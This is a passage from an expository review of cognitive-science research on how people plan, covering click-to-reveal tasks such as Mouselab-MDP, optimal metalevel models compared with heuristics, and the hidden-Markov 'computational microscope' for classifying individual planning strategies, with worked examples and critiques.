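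Memory is a bigger problem for Adjacency. A player could open all the boxes in any order, memorise the payoffs and only then work out what to do, so the order of the look-ups would reveal nothing about their reasoning. Crawford accepts that this could happen, but argues that people mostly didn't do it. They weren't allowed to take notes, and they kept returning to boxes they had already opened. Trained players made all the comparisons needed to find the equilibrium in 89% of cases. The figure was 94% when they chose the equilibrium option and 47% when they didn't.

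The evidence from trained players may not apply to untrained players, since the training could teach people to compare payoffs in pairs. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found that trained players searched very differently from the few untrained players whose choices fitted the equilibrium type.

Hiding the payoffs may also have changed some choices. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no more significant differences between the hidden-payoff and visible-payoff groups than they would expect by chance, but their samples were small. In two-by-two games where only the partner has a dominant option, like the one above, 61% of choices matched the equilibrium when payoffs were hidden, compared with 80% when they were visible.

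Costa-Gomes and Crawford, in *Cognition and behavior in two-person guessing games*, later used 16 games in which strategies are much easier to infer from choices alone. Each player guesses a number and earns more the closer it is to their own target multiplied by their partner's guess. Suppose your target is 0.5 and you can guess from 100 to 900, while your partner's target is 1.5 and they can guess from 300 to 500. If you are naive, you expect your partner to guess 400 on average, so you guess 200. If you are an L2 player, you expect a naive partner to multiply your average guess of 500 by 1.5 and aim for 750, but be capped at 500, so you guess 250. To work this out, you also need to look up your own limits and your partner's target, which a naive player can ignore.

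Because the limits and targets change from game to game, a run of guesses is unlikely to fit one rule by coincidence. Costa-Gomes and Crawford found that most people understood the games and tried to earn as much as possible, but many relied on oversimplified ideas of what others would do. Crawford reports that untrained players whose guesses closely matched one rule also tended to make the look-ups the rule requires, one after another. This is better evidence for Adjacency than the behaviour of trained players, because nobody had taught these people a rule.

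## Clicking to reveal rewards along a route

A player in a matrix game can look up all the payoffs before making a single move, but someone planning a route makes several moves, each of which limits where they can go next. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues (2017) extended Mouselab to route planning in *Mouselab-MDP* by hiding the rewards at places along the way. They released the task, also called Mouselab-MDP, as a free plug-in for online experiments.

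### What the participant does

Participants see a web of grey circles connected by arrows, with a cartoon spider at the starting point. Each circle hides a gain or a loss, and clicking on the circle reveals it. For each click, participants pay a small fee or wait a few seconds. When they have seen enough, they use the arrow keys to move the spider along the arrows until it reaches the end of a route. They receive a circle's gain or loss only when the spider enters it, whether or not they clicked on it first.

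When clicks carry a fee, the score is

score = rewards along the route − λN

where λ is the cost of a click and N is the number of clicks, as *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) sets out. Each click counts as one planning operation, and the program logs the route as well as the search record.

In the matrix games, look-ups were free and players opened nearly every payoff. Charging a fee for each click gives people a reason to reveal only the rewards they expect to use. Revealed rewards also stay on the screen until the trial ends, so people don't have to remember them, but the click record doesn't show when someone looks at a reward again.

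### Two standard webs

Much of the research uses one of two webs. The 17-state web comes from *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022). The six-path web comes from *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* (Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, 2018), and Jain and colleagues later used it to develop their method for classifying strategies.

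| | 17-state web | Six-path web |
|---|---|---|
| Options for the first move | 4 | 3 |
| Circles with hidden rewards | 16 | 12 |
| Possible routes | 8 | 6 |
| Rewards at step 1 | ±5 or ±10 | ±2 or ±4 |
| Rewards at step 2 | ±5 or ±10 | ±4 or ±8 |
| Rewards at step 3 | ±5 or ±10 | ±24 or ±48 |
| Cost of a click | Three-second delay | $1 of game money |
| Where people can click | Next to the start or to an open circle | Anywhere |

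In both webs, the first move leads into an arm, the second continues along it, and the third leads to one of two ends. Each arm therefore contains two routes that share their first two circles. The four possible rewards at each circle are equally likely, so an unopened circle is worth 0 on average.

Researchers also mix these features. For example, one experiment in the 2018 paper used the six-path web with rewards of ±5 or ±10 everywhere.

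If each click carries a fee, researchers know its price, although people may also dislike the effort of clicking. If each click carries a three-second delay instead, researchers have to estimate from each person's behaviour how many points those three seconds are worth to that person.

### Deciding what to think about next

A participant has to choose a route, but before that they have to choose what to look at and when to stop looking. This second problem is also a series of decisions, since what someone learns from one click affects which click they should make next. Researchers call it the *metalevel* problem and describe it as a *metalevel Markov decision process*. It has the same kinds of parts as the route problem:

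- **State:** what the person knows so far, which means the reward in each open circle and a blank for every other circle.
- **Action:** click on a particular closed circle, or stop and move the spider.
- **Transition:** a click replaces a blank with a reward drawn at random from the values possible at that circle. Stopping ends the search.
- **Reward:** each click earns −λ. Stopping earns the expected total of the route that looks best, with every blank counted at its average.

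If b is the person's current state of knowledge, the value of each action is

Q(b, stop) = expected total of the best route given b

Q(b, click) = −λ + average of max Q(b′, a′)

Here b′ is the person's knowledge after the click, the average is over the rewards the click might reveal, and the maximum is over everything the person could do next, including stopping. The optimal planning strategy always takes the action with the highest Q, so it determines both the search order and when to stop, and neither has to be fixed in advance.

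Callaway and colleagues calculate Q by working backwards from the states where nothing is left to click. This takes a lot of computation even for a small web, because the metalevel problem has over four billion states even when the spider can be in only 17 places. According to *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), the metalevel problem is exponentially more complex than the route problem.

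The researchers use the theory to identify the best click in each situation and check how closely people's clicks match. They don't claim that people do this calculation, and Callaway and colleagues say they can't explain how people come close to the optimal strategy.

Other theories also describe how people might plan efficiently, though Kuperwajs and colleagues describe such work as fairly sparse. One proposal is that people search forward to a certain depth and then rely on habit to judge what lies beyond it.

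### What one more click is worth

Suppose every reward in the six-path web is ±5 or ±10 and each click has a fee of 1 point. Before any clicks, every route has an expected total of 0. If a participant opens the first circle on the left arm and finds −10 or −5, they can take another route and still expect 0. If they find 5 or 10, they can take the left arm and expect that amount. The average is (0 + 0 + 5 + 10)/4 = 3.75, so the click is worth 3.75 − 1 = 2.75 points after the fee.

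Now suppose the circle shows 10. The left arm's two routes are each worth 10 on average, and the other routes are worth 0. The table shows what another click would achieve if the person had to stop after it.

| Next click | Best route if it shows −10, −5, 5 or 10 | Average | Gain | Gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second circle on the left arm | 0, 5, 15, 20 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Any circle on another arm | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |
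| One end of the left arm | 10, 10, 15, 20 | 13.75 | 3.75 | 2.75 |

Information is worth paying for only if it could change the choice of route. Whatever the second circle on the left arm shows, the left arm will still be at least as good as the others, so the person would go left anyway. But if an end circle is bad, the person can turn the other way. The best move is therefore to skip the second circle and reveal an end circle.

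The same arithmetic shows why it helps to look at the ends first in the standard six-path web. Before the fee, the first click is worth (2 + 4)/4 = 1.5 points at step 1, 3 points at step 2 and 18 points at step 3. A strategy that inspects possible final outcomes first is called a *goal-setting strategy*. If an end shows 48, no single further click could reveal a better route, so it makes sense to stop.

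People should also click more when rewards vary more and when the fee per click is lower. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) describes an experiment designed to test whether people learn to do this. The experiment combines a high or low fee with a wide or narrow range of rewards.

### How closely people's clicks matched

In the 2018 paper, Callaway and colleagues compared people's clicks with the optimal strategy and several alternatives. The first experiment used the web from the worked example. The researchers recruited 60 people online, excluded nine who had not followed or understood the instructions, and gave each person 30 problems.

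Each strategy has a *click model*, which gives the probability of a search record if someone is using that strategy. At each point, the model uses the softmax rule to assign probabilities to the available clicks and to stopping, and it allows for some completely random actions. The alternative strategies include breadth-first, depth-first and best-first search, each combined with satisficing and pruning.

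The optimal strategy fitted best, followed by best-first search, but neither predicted individual clicks very well. On a scale where random clicking scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, the optimal strategy scored 0.115 and best-first search 0.083. Some of this error is unavoidable because the web is symmetrical and many clicks are equally good. For example, nobody could predict which of the three arms a person would try first.

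People earned an average of 6.54 points per problem, about 70% of the 9.33 that the optimal strategy yields. In 98.6% of trials they took the best route given what they had seen, so nearly all the shortfall came from how they searched.

About 45% of participants' decisions about what to click and when to stop were not optimal, but they still captured 86.8% of the value that planning could have added, so many of the mistakes must have lost them few points. Roughly two-thirds of the mistakes were clicks on the wrong circle, 28.3% were stopping too early, and 6.3% were stopping too late. I am cautious about calling the early stops mistakes, because the calculation counts only the 1-point fee against each click. If clicking also takes effort, stopping a little earlier could be the right decision.

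The clearest departure was that people preferred to look at places in the order they would visit them. After finding a large gain in the first circle of an arm, they looked at the next circle 51.5% of the time and skipped to an end 28.9% of the time. In the worked example, looking at the next circle loses a point on average.

In a second experiment, with 53 people in the analysis, some people had the standard six-path web, with the largest stakes at the ends, and the others had the same rewards in reverse order, with the largest stakes at the start. In the first group, 95.0% of first clicks were on an end, compared with 0.3% in the second. The forward-searching alternatives can't produce the first group's backward search. But people had been told where the large rewards were and had practised on ten problems with all the rewards visible, so the result doesn't show that people can work out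 an unfamiliar environment for themselves.

### Forty-eight heuristics

A fair objection to the 2018 comparison is that it tested the optimal strategy against weak alternatives. Callaway and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2022, with four preregistered experiments.

| Experiment | People recruited | People analysed | Task | Clicks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 95 | 17-state web | Forwards only |
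| 2 | 313 | 298 | Four separate routes of five steps, with three reward patterns | Forwards only |
| 3 | 319 | 291 | 17-state web, with three reward patterns | Anywhere |
| 4 | 137 | 93 | Road trip through a map of 11 cities | Any city |

The researchers built 48 heuristic models by combining three search orders (breadth-first, depth-first and best-first) with four optional ways to limit planning: satisficing, pruning, a depth limit, and a rule they call *best versus next*, which ends the search when the best route is far enough ahead of the second-best. Each option can be on or off, giving 16 combinations for each search order.

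The probability of stopping combines satisficing and best versus next in one formula:

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f = w₁·V(best) + w₂·[V(best) − V(next)] + θ

V(best) and V(next) are the expected totals of the two best routes. If w₂ is zero, the person is satisficing, and if w₁ is zero, the decision to stop depends only on the best route's lead over the second best. The constant θ sets how readily the person stops.

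The 48 models have three to nine adjustable parameters. To prevent flexible models from scoring best just by fitting noise, the researchers fitted each model to most of a person's trials and scored it on the rest, which the pruning study did not do for its 91% figure.

The researchers also tested a model that picks whichever click would be most useful if the person had to stop clicking right afterwards. They call this model "myopic" because it considers only the next click, which is different from planning only one step of the route. I'll call it the one-click model.

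### Matching search to the environment

In the first experiment, people opened a circle on a route with the highest expected total 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. This pattern resembles best-first search, which is close to optimal on this web. People earned 0.92 fewer points per trial than the best possible score for the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have earned by clicking at random.

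The optimal strategy is slightly more complex than best-first search. When clicks cost little, it is sometimes better to try an unexplored route than to keep looking along one that is only moderately good. As this predicts, people who clicked more followed best-first search less closely. Random clicking would produce some of this correlation, but the correlation remained after correcting for that (−0.35, down from −0.48).

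People were more likely to stop clicking when the best route had a high expected total, and more likely still when that total was well above the second-best route's. This gap affected people less than it should have, with an estimated standardised effect on stopping of 1.68, compared with 4.64 for the optimal strategy.

Overall, the optimal model predicted people's clicks better than the one-click model and all 48 heuristics. Its *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the data, exceeded that of every best-first model by more than 1,250, or about 13 per person.

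The second experiment tested whether people change their search order when the environment changes. It used four routes that separated at the first move and then ran for five steps without branching. Large rewards could be anywhere for one group, only at the first step for another, and only at the end of each route for the last. In that last group, the end of a route was worth either 20 points (two times in three) or −40, and nearly all the other circles were worth 1 or −1.

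This last group also shows why the one-click model does badly. People could only click forwards, so they had to open four nearly worthless circles before they could see the end of a route. If a click costs 1 point, the one-click model never clicks, because opening the first circle alone gains only 0.5 points. Opening all five circles costs 5 points but gains about 13, because the person can take the route if it ends in 20 and take another if it doesn't.

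As predicted, depth-first search described people best when the stakes were at the end, breadth-first when they were at the start, and best-first when they could be anywhere. When the researchers included all the heuristic models, the optimal model still fitted best in the two groups with stakes at the start or the end. But in the group with equal stakes everywhere, best-first search with a best-versus-next rule fitted better than the optimal model by 2,150 units. This margin was larger than the optimal model's smallest lead over best-first search in the first experiment, which had a similar number of people.

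### A preference for searching forwards

The first two experiments could not have detected backward planning, because people could open only circles next to the start or next to one they had already opened. The third experiment removed this restriction. When the stakes grew larger towards the ends, people were most likely to click on an end first, as in the 2018 paper.

When the stakes were equal everywhere, people mostly searched forwards. The first two circles on an arm are equally informative because both routes along the arm pass through them, but they strongly preferred to start with the nearer one. Overall, 92.4% of their clicks were on circles whose predecessor was already open, compared with 75.5% for the optimal strategy.

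The researchers therefore added a parameter for forward-search bias to every model, which improved the models' predictions considerably. The optimal model fitted best under all three reward patterns, with or without this parameter.

The fourth experiment tested whether this would hold in a more realistic task. People played travel agents and planned a cheap route to a destination. A night in a hotel cost $25, $35, $50 or $100, and they had to type a city's name to see its price. Unlike in the webs, different roads could lead to the same city.

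Here, the optimal model fitted best only with a forward bias, which let it beat the other models by 295 units. Without the bias, breadth-first search fitted best, because it searches forwards by default. People looked up a city before looking up any city that led to it only 7.2% of the time, and they were more likely to do so when it was more useful.

Callaway and colleagues suggest that forward search may come more naturally because people can imagine what an action will lead to, but have to work out which action could have led to an outcome. In everyday life, people also often don't know which places they can reach until they have thought through the earlier steps. Searching forwards put people at very little disadvantage in these experiments. With equal stakes, a strategy that only searched forwards did almost as well as the best strategy without that restriction.

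### Does anyone follow the optimal strategy?

A model can have the best overall fit without being the best description of any individual, so these results don't establish that people plan optimally except for preferring to search forwards. Suppose three people each follow a different heuristic, and the log-likelihoods are as follows (higher is better).

| Model | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
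|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Breadth-first | −80 | −130 | −130 | −340 |
| Depth-first | −130 | −80 | −130 | −340 |
| Best-first | −130 | −130 | −80 | −340 |

For each person, some heuristic fits better than the optimal model. The optimal model still has the best total fit across people, by 40 units, because it fits no one very badly.

The real results are less extreme, but they do show large differences between people. In the first 2022 experiment, the best-fitting model was the optimal one for 45 people, a best-first one for 41, and some other model for nine. This count may slightly favour best-first search, since there were many versions of it and only one optimal model. Even so, people were split almost equally between the two, which the large overall margin does not show. Best-first search is close to optimal on that web, so the 41 people may have planned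 well without following the optimal strategy.

The 2018 data vary even more. Callaway and colleagues found that the share of a person's planning decisions that matched the optimal strategy ranged from 0% to 80.8%, with an average of 48.0%. When Jain and colleagues classified individual trials on the standard six-path web, the most common strategy accounted for only 36.6% of them.

The optimal model's success also depends on which heuristics it is compared with. In the 2022 paper, it fit better than the original heuristics in seven of the eight environments. The researchers suspected that this was because it had a better stopping rule, which uses the full range of rewards that might still turn up, while the heuristics use only averages. Giving the heuristics stopping rules that also use the full range made them fit much better, and the optimal model then fit best in six environments. A better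 list of heuristics might reduce its lead further.

Alternatively, people may plan optimally but with different costs. Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, estimates these costs for each person, including an extra cost for looking further into the future. Someone who never clicks on the ends may therefore be planning optimally given their high cost of looking ahead. However, almost any search record looks optimal if researchers can choose the costs to fit it. Felso therefore also ran an experiment that changed people's planning costs, and could reliably recover differences in the cost of looking ahead for around 70% of participants.

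## Classifying each trial as one of 79 strategies

The model comparisons in the previous section identify the one model that best describes a person, or a whole group, over an entire experiment. But people may change how they plan from one trial to the next, so Jain and colleagues developed the *computational microscope*, a statistical method that labels each trial separately. It takes one person's search records from the Mouselab-MDP task and returns the most probable series of strategies, one per trial, from a list of 79.

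### Writing the list by hand

The list came from an experiment in which 164 people each solved about 30 problems on the standard six-path web, where the ends are worth ±24 or ±48. The researchers went through the nearly 5,000 resulting search records one at a time and wrote a new strategy whenever none already on the list could have produced the record. They treated records with no visible pattern as random clicking and stopped once the list covered everyone's records.

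Each strategy is a procedure for choosing which circles to open and when to stop. One is to open the circles at the ends of the paths in random order until one shows 48. In the six-path web, this is close to the optimal strategy. Another is to open the circles one step from the start until one shows a gain. When a strategy allows several equally suitable clicks, the choice among them is random. All 79 strategies finish by taking the best route given the opened circles, so the microscope uses only the clicks to classify a trial.

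Covering every record doesn't show that the list is correct, because the researchers added a strategy whenever a record didn't fit, and random clicking covered the rest. They also had to judge how finely to divide the records. An earlier version of the method, in *Measuring how people learn how to plan* (Jain, Callaway and Lieder, 2019), used only 38 strategies to describe 176 people's clicks on the same kind of web. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* adds the practical objection that reading every record by hand takes a long time and would be hard to repeat for many new tasks.

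### Turning a recipe into probabilities

People rarely follow a strategy perfectly, so if the microscope rejected a strategy after one click that didn't fit it, it would reject nearly all of them. Each strategy's click model therefore gives unsuitable clicks a low probability, but never zero.

The click model describes every possible click with 51 *features*. Some features concern the circle's position, such as how many steps it is from the start. Others depend on what the person has seen so far, such as the expected total of the best route through that circle. A strategy S gives each feature f a weight w, and the score of a click c, given what the person knows (b), is

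score(c, b) = w₁f₁(c, b) + w₂f₂(c, b) + … + w₅₁f₅₁(c, b)

Stopping gets a score in the same way. The softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities, and multiplying these over all n decisions in a trial, including the decision to stop, gives the probability of the whole search record:

P(record | S) = ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ [exp(score(cᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(score(c, bᵢ)/τ)]

The sum runs over every action available to the person at that point. The parameter τ corresponds to 1/β in the earlier softmax formula, so a person with a high τ deviates from the strategy more often. The researchers estimate τ from that person's clicks.

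Suppose a simplified strategy uses only two features. The first has a weight of 5 and is 1 for an end circle and 0 for any other. The second has a weight of 10 and is −1 for every click if the last circle opened showed the highest possible reward, and 0 otherwise. Stopping always scores 0.

Before the first click, each of the six ends scores 5, and the other six circles and stopping score 0. With τ = 1, the probability of opening each end is about 0.165, so the person opens one of the ends 99% of the time. If that end shows 48, the scores of the remaining ends drop to −5 and those of the other circles to −10, so the person stops with probability 0.97. The record "open this end, see 48, stop" therefore has a probability of 0.165 × 0.97 = 0.16. With τ = 2, it falls to about 0.10. If the strategy's weight of 5 were instead on circles one step away, the first click alone would have a probability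 of only 0.002.

To set the 51 weights, the researchers simulated each recipe many times and found the weights that made the simulated clicks most probable. The click model therefore approximates the written recipe, and the features limit how accurate it can be.

### Using the trials before and after

A single trial may contain only one or two clicks, which could fit several strategies. The microscope therefore also uses the person's other trials. In its model, a person repeats the previous trial's strategy with probability p_stay and otherwise switches to one of the other 78, all equally likely. On the first trial, all 79 are equally likely.

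This makes the method a *hidden Markov model*. The strategies are hidden, each depends only on the one before, and each produces a search record that researchers can see. The probability of a full series of strategies, together with the records, is

(1/79) × P(record 1 | S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(record 2 | S₂) × …

and so on up to the last trial.

This example has only three strategies: forward search (F), goal-setting (G) and random clicking (R). Let p_stay be 0.8, so each of the two possible switches has a probability of 0.1. On trial 1, the person's record has a probability of 0.02 under F and 0.001 under each of the others. On trial 2, it has a probability of 0.010 under F, 0.012 under G and 0.001 under R. The table shows the three leading series, without the factor of 1/3 that they all share.

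| Series | Calculation | Result, in millionths | Result if G has 0.1 on trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, F | 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.010 | 160 | 160 |
| F, G | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.012 | 24 | 200 |
| G, G | 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.012 | 9.6 | 80 |

The second record is slightly more probable under G than under F, but the best series is F, F because this small advantage doesn't make up for the low probability of a switch. If the probability of the second record under G rises to 0.1, the best series becomes F, G.

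In this example, staying is eight times as probable as switching to a particular strategy, so the microscope infers a switch only if the record fits the new strategy more than eight times as well as the old one. With 79 strategies, if p_stay is still 0.8, each particular switch has a probability of 0.2/78, and staying is 312 times as probable. Someone who tries a new strategy for one trial and then goes back makes two switches, so the record from that trial has to fit the new strategy about 97,000 times as well as the old one. Many records are that distinctive, but the microscope can miss a brief change of strategy if the clicks on that trial are ambiguous.

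With 79 strategies and 30 trials, there are about 10⁵⁷ possible series, too many to check one by one. The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the best one without listing them all. After each trial, it keeps only the best series ending in each strategy. In the example, a series ending in G on trial 2 could have F on trial 1, with a value of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or G, with a value of 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. The algorithm keeps only the series with F, since later trials can't reverse their order. After the last trial, it picks the best remaining series and traces it back to trial 1, so evidence from later trials can change the label on an earlier one.

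The algorithm returns the most probable series, which may not be very probable. In the first version of the example, F, F has about 80% of the total probability of all nine possible series. In the second version, the most probable series is F, G, with only 44%, while F, F has 35%. A graph of the returned labels would show a switch on trial 2 in the second version, but not how uncertain that switch is.

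In the 2019 paper's simulated data, classifying each trial by itself found the right strategy 81% of the time. Also using the neighbouring trials, through a model of how people switch strategies, raised this to about 88%. The paper compares three such models: one in which people jump to any strategy, one in which they move gradually to similar strategies, and a mixture. All three did about equally well, so most of the improvement probably came from their shared assumption that people often repeat a strategy.

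For the 2022 version, Jain and colleagues modeled changes of strategy as jumps. They measured the similarity between strategies in six ways and found that people were no more likely to switch to a similar strategy than to a very different one. The model with jumps also fitted people's records best.

### Thirteen types

The researchers then grouped the 79 strategies by comparing the search records that each pair produces in simulations. They used a standard clustering method that merges the most similar strategies step by step. This gives a hierarchy with no natural number of groups, so the researchers picked the level they found easiest to interpret.

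| Type | Strategies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting, exhaustive backward planning | 4 | Open ends until one shows a gain, open the circles leading to it, and repeat until everything is open |
| Maximizing goal-setting, exhaustive backward planning | 1 | Open all ends, then work back from each, best first |
| Maximizing goal-setting, limited backward planning | 10 | Open ends until one shows the highest possible reward |
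| Frugal goal-setting | 10 | Open ends until one shows a gain |
| First steps towards the best ends | 1 | Open all ends, then the first circles on the routes to the best ones |
| First steps towards the best ends, with satisficing | 1 | The same, but stop opening ends once one shows the highest possible reward |
| Similar to breadth-first search | 3 | Open everything one step away, then two, then three |
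| Middle-out planning | 1 | Open the second-step circles, then the first-step circles, then the ends |
| Similar to best-first search | 5 | Open all first-step circles, then continue from the best open circle |
| Local search | 12 | Open everything on one arm before starting another |
| Frugal planning | 4 | Open nothing |
| Myopic planning | 10 | Open first-step circles until one shows a gain |
| Miscellaneous | 17 | Click at random |

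The names can mislead, since only three of the ten "myopic planning" strategies are limited to the first step. Most of the others start there and continue along the routes, and two start at the ends. One of these two involves opening the ends arm by arm until the highest possible reward appears, which is hard to distinguish from goal-setting. A large share of "myopic planning" in an experiment therefore doesn't mean that people looked only one step ahead, and it's safer to check which individual strategies make up that share.

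### Recovering strategies from simulated people

Nobody knows which strategy a real person used on a given trial, so the researchers tested the microscope on 2,500 simulated people whose strategies they knew. Each simulated person completed 31 trials on the six-path web, with clicks at least as random as those in real data. Each of five groups of 500 changed strategies in a different way.

| How the simulated people changed strategies | Strategy correct | Type correct |
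|---|---|---|
| Picked one at random on each trial | 76% | 91% |
| Moved gradually to similar strategies | 77% | 91% |
| Jumped to any strategy | 88% | 96% |
| Mixed gradual moves and jumps | 82% | 94% |
| Learned which strategies earned the most | 76% | 90% |
| All groups | 80% | 92% |

These results are well above chance, since guessing would find the right strategy about 1% of the time and the right type about 13% of the time. When the microscope inferred the wrong strategy, that strategy was still of the right type in about 60% of cases.

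The microscope was most accurate, labelling 88% of trials correctly, for the group whose strategy changes exactly matched the microscope's assumptions. The last group is probably a better guide to real experiments, because its members learned from their results and the researchers had fitted the learning model to real people's data. The microscope labelled 76% of that group's trials correctly.

A more basic limitation is that all the simulated people used strategies from the list, and their clicks came from the same click models that the microscope uses to identify strategies. The test shows that the software works and that the 79 strategies are different enough to tell apart, but it doesn't test what happens when people use a strategy that isn't on the list. The microscope would have to label their trials as the closest match on the list or as random clicking. Researchers could test this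 by removing some strategies from the list, simulating people who use them, and checking which labels their trials get.

### Strategies that leave the same record

Accuracy also varied widely between strategies, which the 80% average doesn't show. The researchers measured this by simulating each strategy on 1,000 problems and classifying each trial separately. On the six-path web, they report an average accuracy of 91.8% across all strategies but one. The exception opens two more ends after finding a gain, and the microscope classified it correctly only about 15% of the time. It was usually misclassified as a strategy that opens one more end after finding at least 24. Every gain at an end is at least 24, so the two strategies differ by a single click.

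The figure of 91.8% is probably too high, because the calculation must have counted ties as correct. For example, one strategy opens one first-step circle and stops, while another opens first-step circles until it finds a gain. Half the time, the first circle shows a gain, and both strategies produce the same record. A method that has to name one strategy must get this record wrong for one of them, yet the reported accuracy is 100% for both. The 80% from the simulated people is a safer estimate, because there the researchers compared a single inferred strategy for each trial with the true one.

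Some of the strategies that are hardest to tell apart are also among the most common. The researchers call the microscope confident when the best-fitting strategy makes a record at least 1.5 times as likely as the second best. Six strategies typically fell short of this ratio on both webs tested, and they accounted for 44% of real people's search records. One of the six is the near-optimal strategy of opening ends until one shows 48.

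It's easy to see why this strategy causes trouble. Compare it with two others from the same six:

- **Continue if there is no 48.** This strategy also stops at the first 48, but if none of the ends shows 48, it goes on to open the first-step circles. At least one of the six ends shows 48 in 1 − 0.75⁶ = 82% of problems, and in all of these the two strategies produce the same kind of record.
- **Stop at any gain.** This strategy stops at 24 as well as 48. It matches the near-optimal strategy whenever the first gain happens to be 48, which is about half the time.

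The differences should show up over several trials. For example, someone who keeps searching after finding 24 isn't following a rule of stopping at any gain. But the microscope can combine evidence across trials only while the person sticks to one strategy, and people who are still learning may not. Confusing the three strategies matters little for many research questions, since all three start with the ends, but it matters much more for research on stopping rules, because that is where they differ.

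When the microscope's classification was uncertain on the six-path web, there was usually only one serious alternative. In 57% of these cases, all the alternatives were of the same type as the chosen strategy, so reporting types instead of strategies removes some of the uncertainty, but much of it remains.

### How well the list fits real clicks

For real people, the researchers compared the average probability that the best-fitting strategies assigned to each click with the probability under random clicking. They used four webs, three with the same six-path layout and one with five steps.

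| Web | Best-fitting strategies | Random clicking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-path, largest stakes at the ends | 0.38 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| Six-path, equal stakes everywhere | 0.50 | 0.09 | 5.6 |
| Six-path, largest stakes at the start | 0.37 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| Five-step, largest stakes at the ends | 0.19 | 0.03 | 6.3 |

Some of the error behind the probability of 0.38 is unavoidable, as in the 2018 comparison. Suppose a person opens ends in random order and stops after finding 48 on the third click. The best possible predictions are 1/6, 1/5 and 1/4 for the three clicks and 1 for stopping, which average 0.40. Random clicking would give this record an average of about 0.09, because it starts with 13 equally likely options (12 circles and stopping). The result for the first web is therefore close to what one might see if people followed listed strategies almost perfectly.

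However, the comparison favours the list because the microscope picks from 79 strategies using the clicks themselves, so some strategy will often fit well by luck. A stricter test would choose the strategy using some of a person's trials and score it on others, as the researchers did in the comparison of 48 heuristics described in the previous section. It would also help to measure how well the best of the 79 strategies fits clicks made at random.

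More reassuringly, the list beats random clicking by an even larger factor on the other three webs, although the researchers wrote it from clicks on the first. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on how many circles a web has and how many of them people open, but they suggest that the list captures more than the quirks of one experiment.

Several strategies can fit the same clicks equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove that the labels are right. As a further check, the researchers confirmed that the labels changed in the expected direction when people received feedback or faced a different web.

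### One strategy per trial, and only on some webs

The microscope assumes that a person follows one strategy throughout a trial, so it cannot represent a switch partway through. Someone might open the first-step circles, realise that these rewards are tiny, and switch to the ends. The microscope would probably assign this trial to a listed strategy that opens all the first-step circles and then the ends. Some of the 79 strategies may therefore be two strategies used one after the other.

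Jain and colleagues contrast their method with one by Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, who assumed that every strategy in a person's repertoire influences every decision. They describe a method by Lee, Gluck and Walsh as closer to their own, because it also identifies a strategy for each trial. Lee, Gluck and Walsh designed their method for one-step choices, and it distinguishes only four strategies. However, it combines search records with choices and verbal reports, so one kind of evidence can reveal errors in another.

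The software is less general than the theory. It works only on symmetric webs without circular routes, because the researchers defined its features for such webs, and an irregular road map would need new ones. All clicks must also cost the same, and rewards must be attached to places, not to the roads between them.

A new task may also need new strategies. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He and Lieder, 2024) used a web in which each click deducted 1 point for a circle one step away, 3 points for a circle two steps away and 30 points for an end. Exactly one arm began with a gain, and its two ends were always worth 50 and −50. The best strategy was to find that arm and open just one of its ends, since this also reveals what the other is worth. None of the 79 strategies does this. The closest opens all the first-step circles and then one end at random. The researchers had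 to write a separate rule to recognise the new strategy, and they expanded the feature set to 63 features, partly to capture habits such as clicking where one has often clicked before.

Any effect that the clicking task has on how people plan also affects the microscope's results. Jain and colleagues argue that comparisons between groups should still hold if the groups would differ in the same way when information is easier to get. They also suggest that clicking may resemble everyday planning more closely than an open display does, because people usually can't look up the outcome of a choice and have to make an effort to imagine it. This is plausible, but testing it requires a direct comparison with people who plan entirely in their heads.

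### Reading feature weights as mental systems

The researchers also use the weights to estimate what drives a person's planning. They sort the 51 features into five groups, which they link to decision systems and other influences proposed in psychology and neuroscience.

| Group | Features | Example of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlovian (automatic attraction to gains and avoidance of losses) | 14 | Is the circle on the route that looks best so far? |
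| Model-free values and heuristics (learned habits and rules of thumb) | 14 | Is the circle an end? |
| Model-based metareasoning (working out which click would be most informative) | 6 | How uncertain is the circle's reward? |
| Satisficing and stopping | 16 | Has the person seen the highest possible reward? |
| Avoiding mental effort | 1 | Is this a click, or a decision to stop? |

They add up a strategy's weights in each group, reversing the sign of a weight if its feature represents less of that influence. They then divide the size of each total by the sum of all five sizes. For example, if the totals are 2, −3, 1, 3 and 1, the sizes add up to 10, so the groups' relative influences are 20%, 30%, 10%, 30% and 10%.

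These percentages summarize a strategy's click model, but there are good reasons not to read them as measurements of separate systems in the mind. One reason is that features from different groups can predict the same clicks. In the standard six-path web, the ends are also the circles with the most uncertain rewards, with a standard deviation of about 38 points, compared with 6 at the second step and 3 at the first. A weight of 0.1 on uncertainty raises the score of an end above that of a second-step circle by about 3.2. A weight of 3.2 on "is the circle an end?" has the same effect. The two models would predict almost identical clicks, but the first counts as metareasoning and the second as a rule of thumb. A web where all circles have equally uncertain rewards would separate the two explanations.

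This example also shows that the size of a weight depends on the feature's units, so the percentages make sense only if all the features are on a common scale. Even then, positive and negative weights within a group can cancel out, which makes a strong influence look weak. Because the index ignores the sign of each group's total, a strategy that avoids uncertain circles can also score as high on metareasoning as one that seeks them out.

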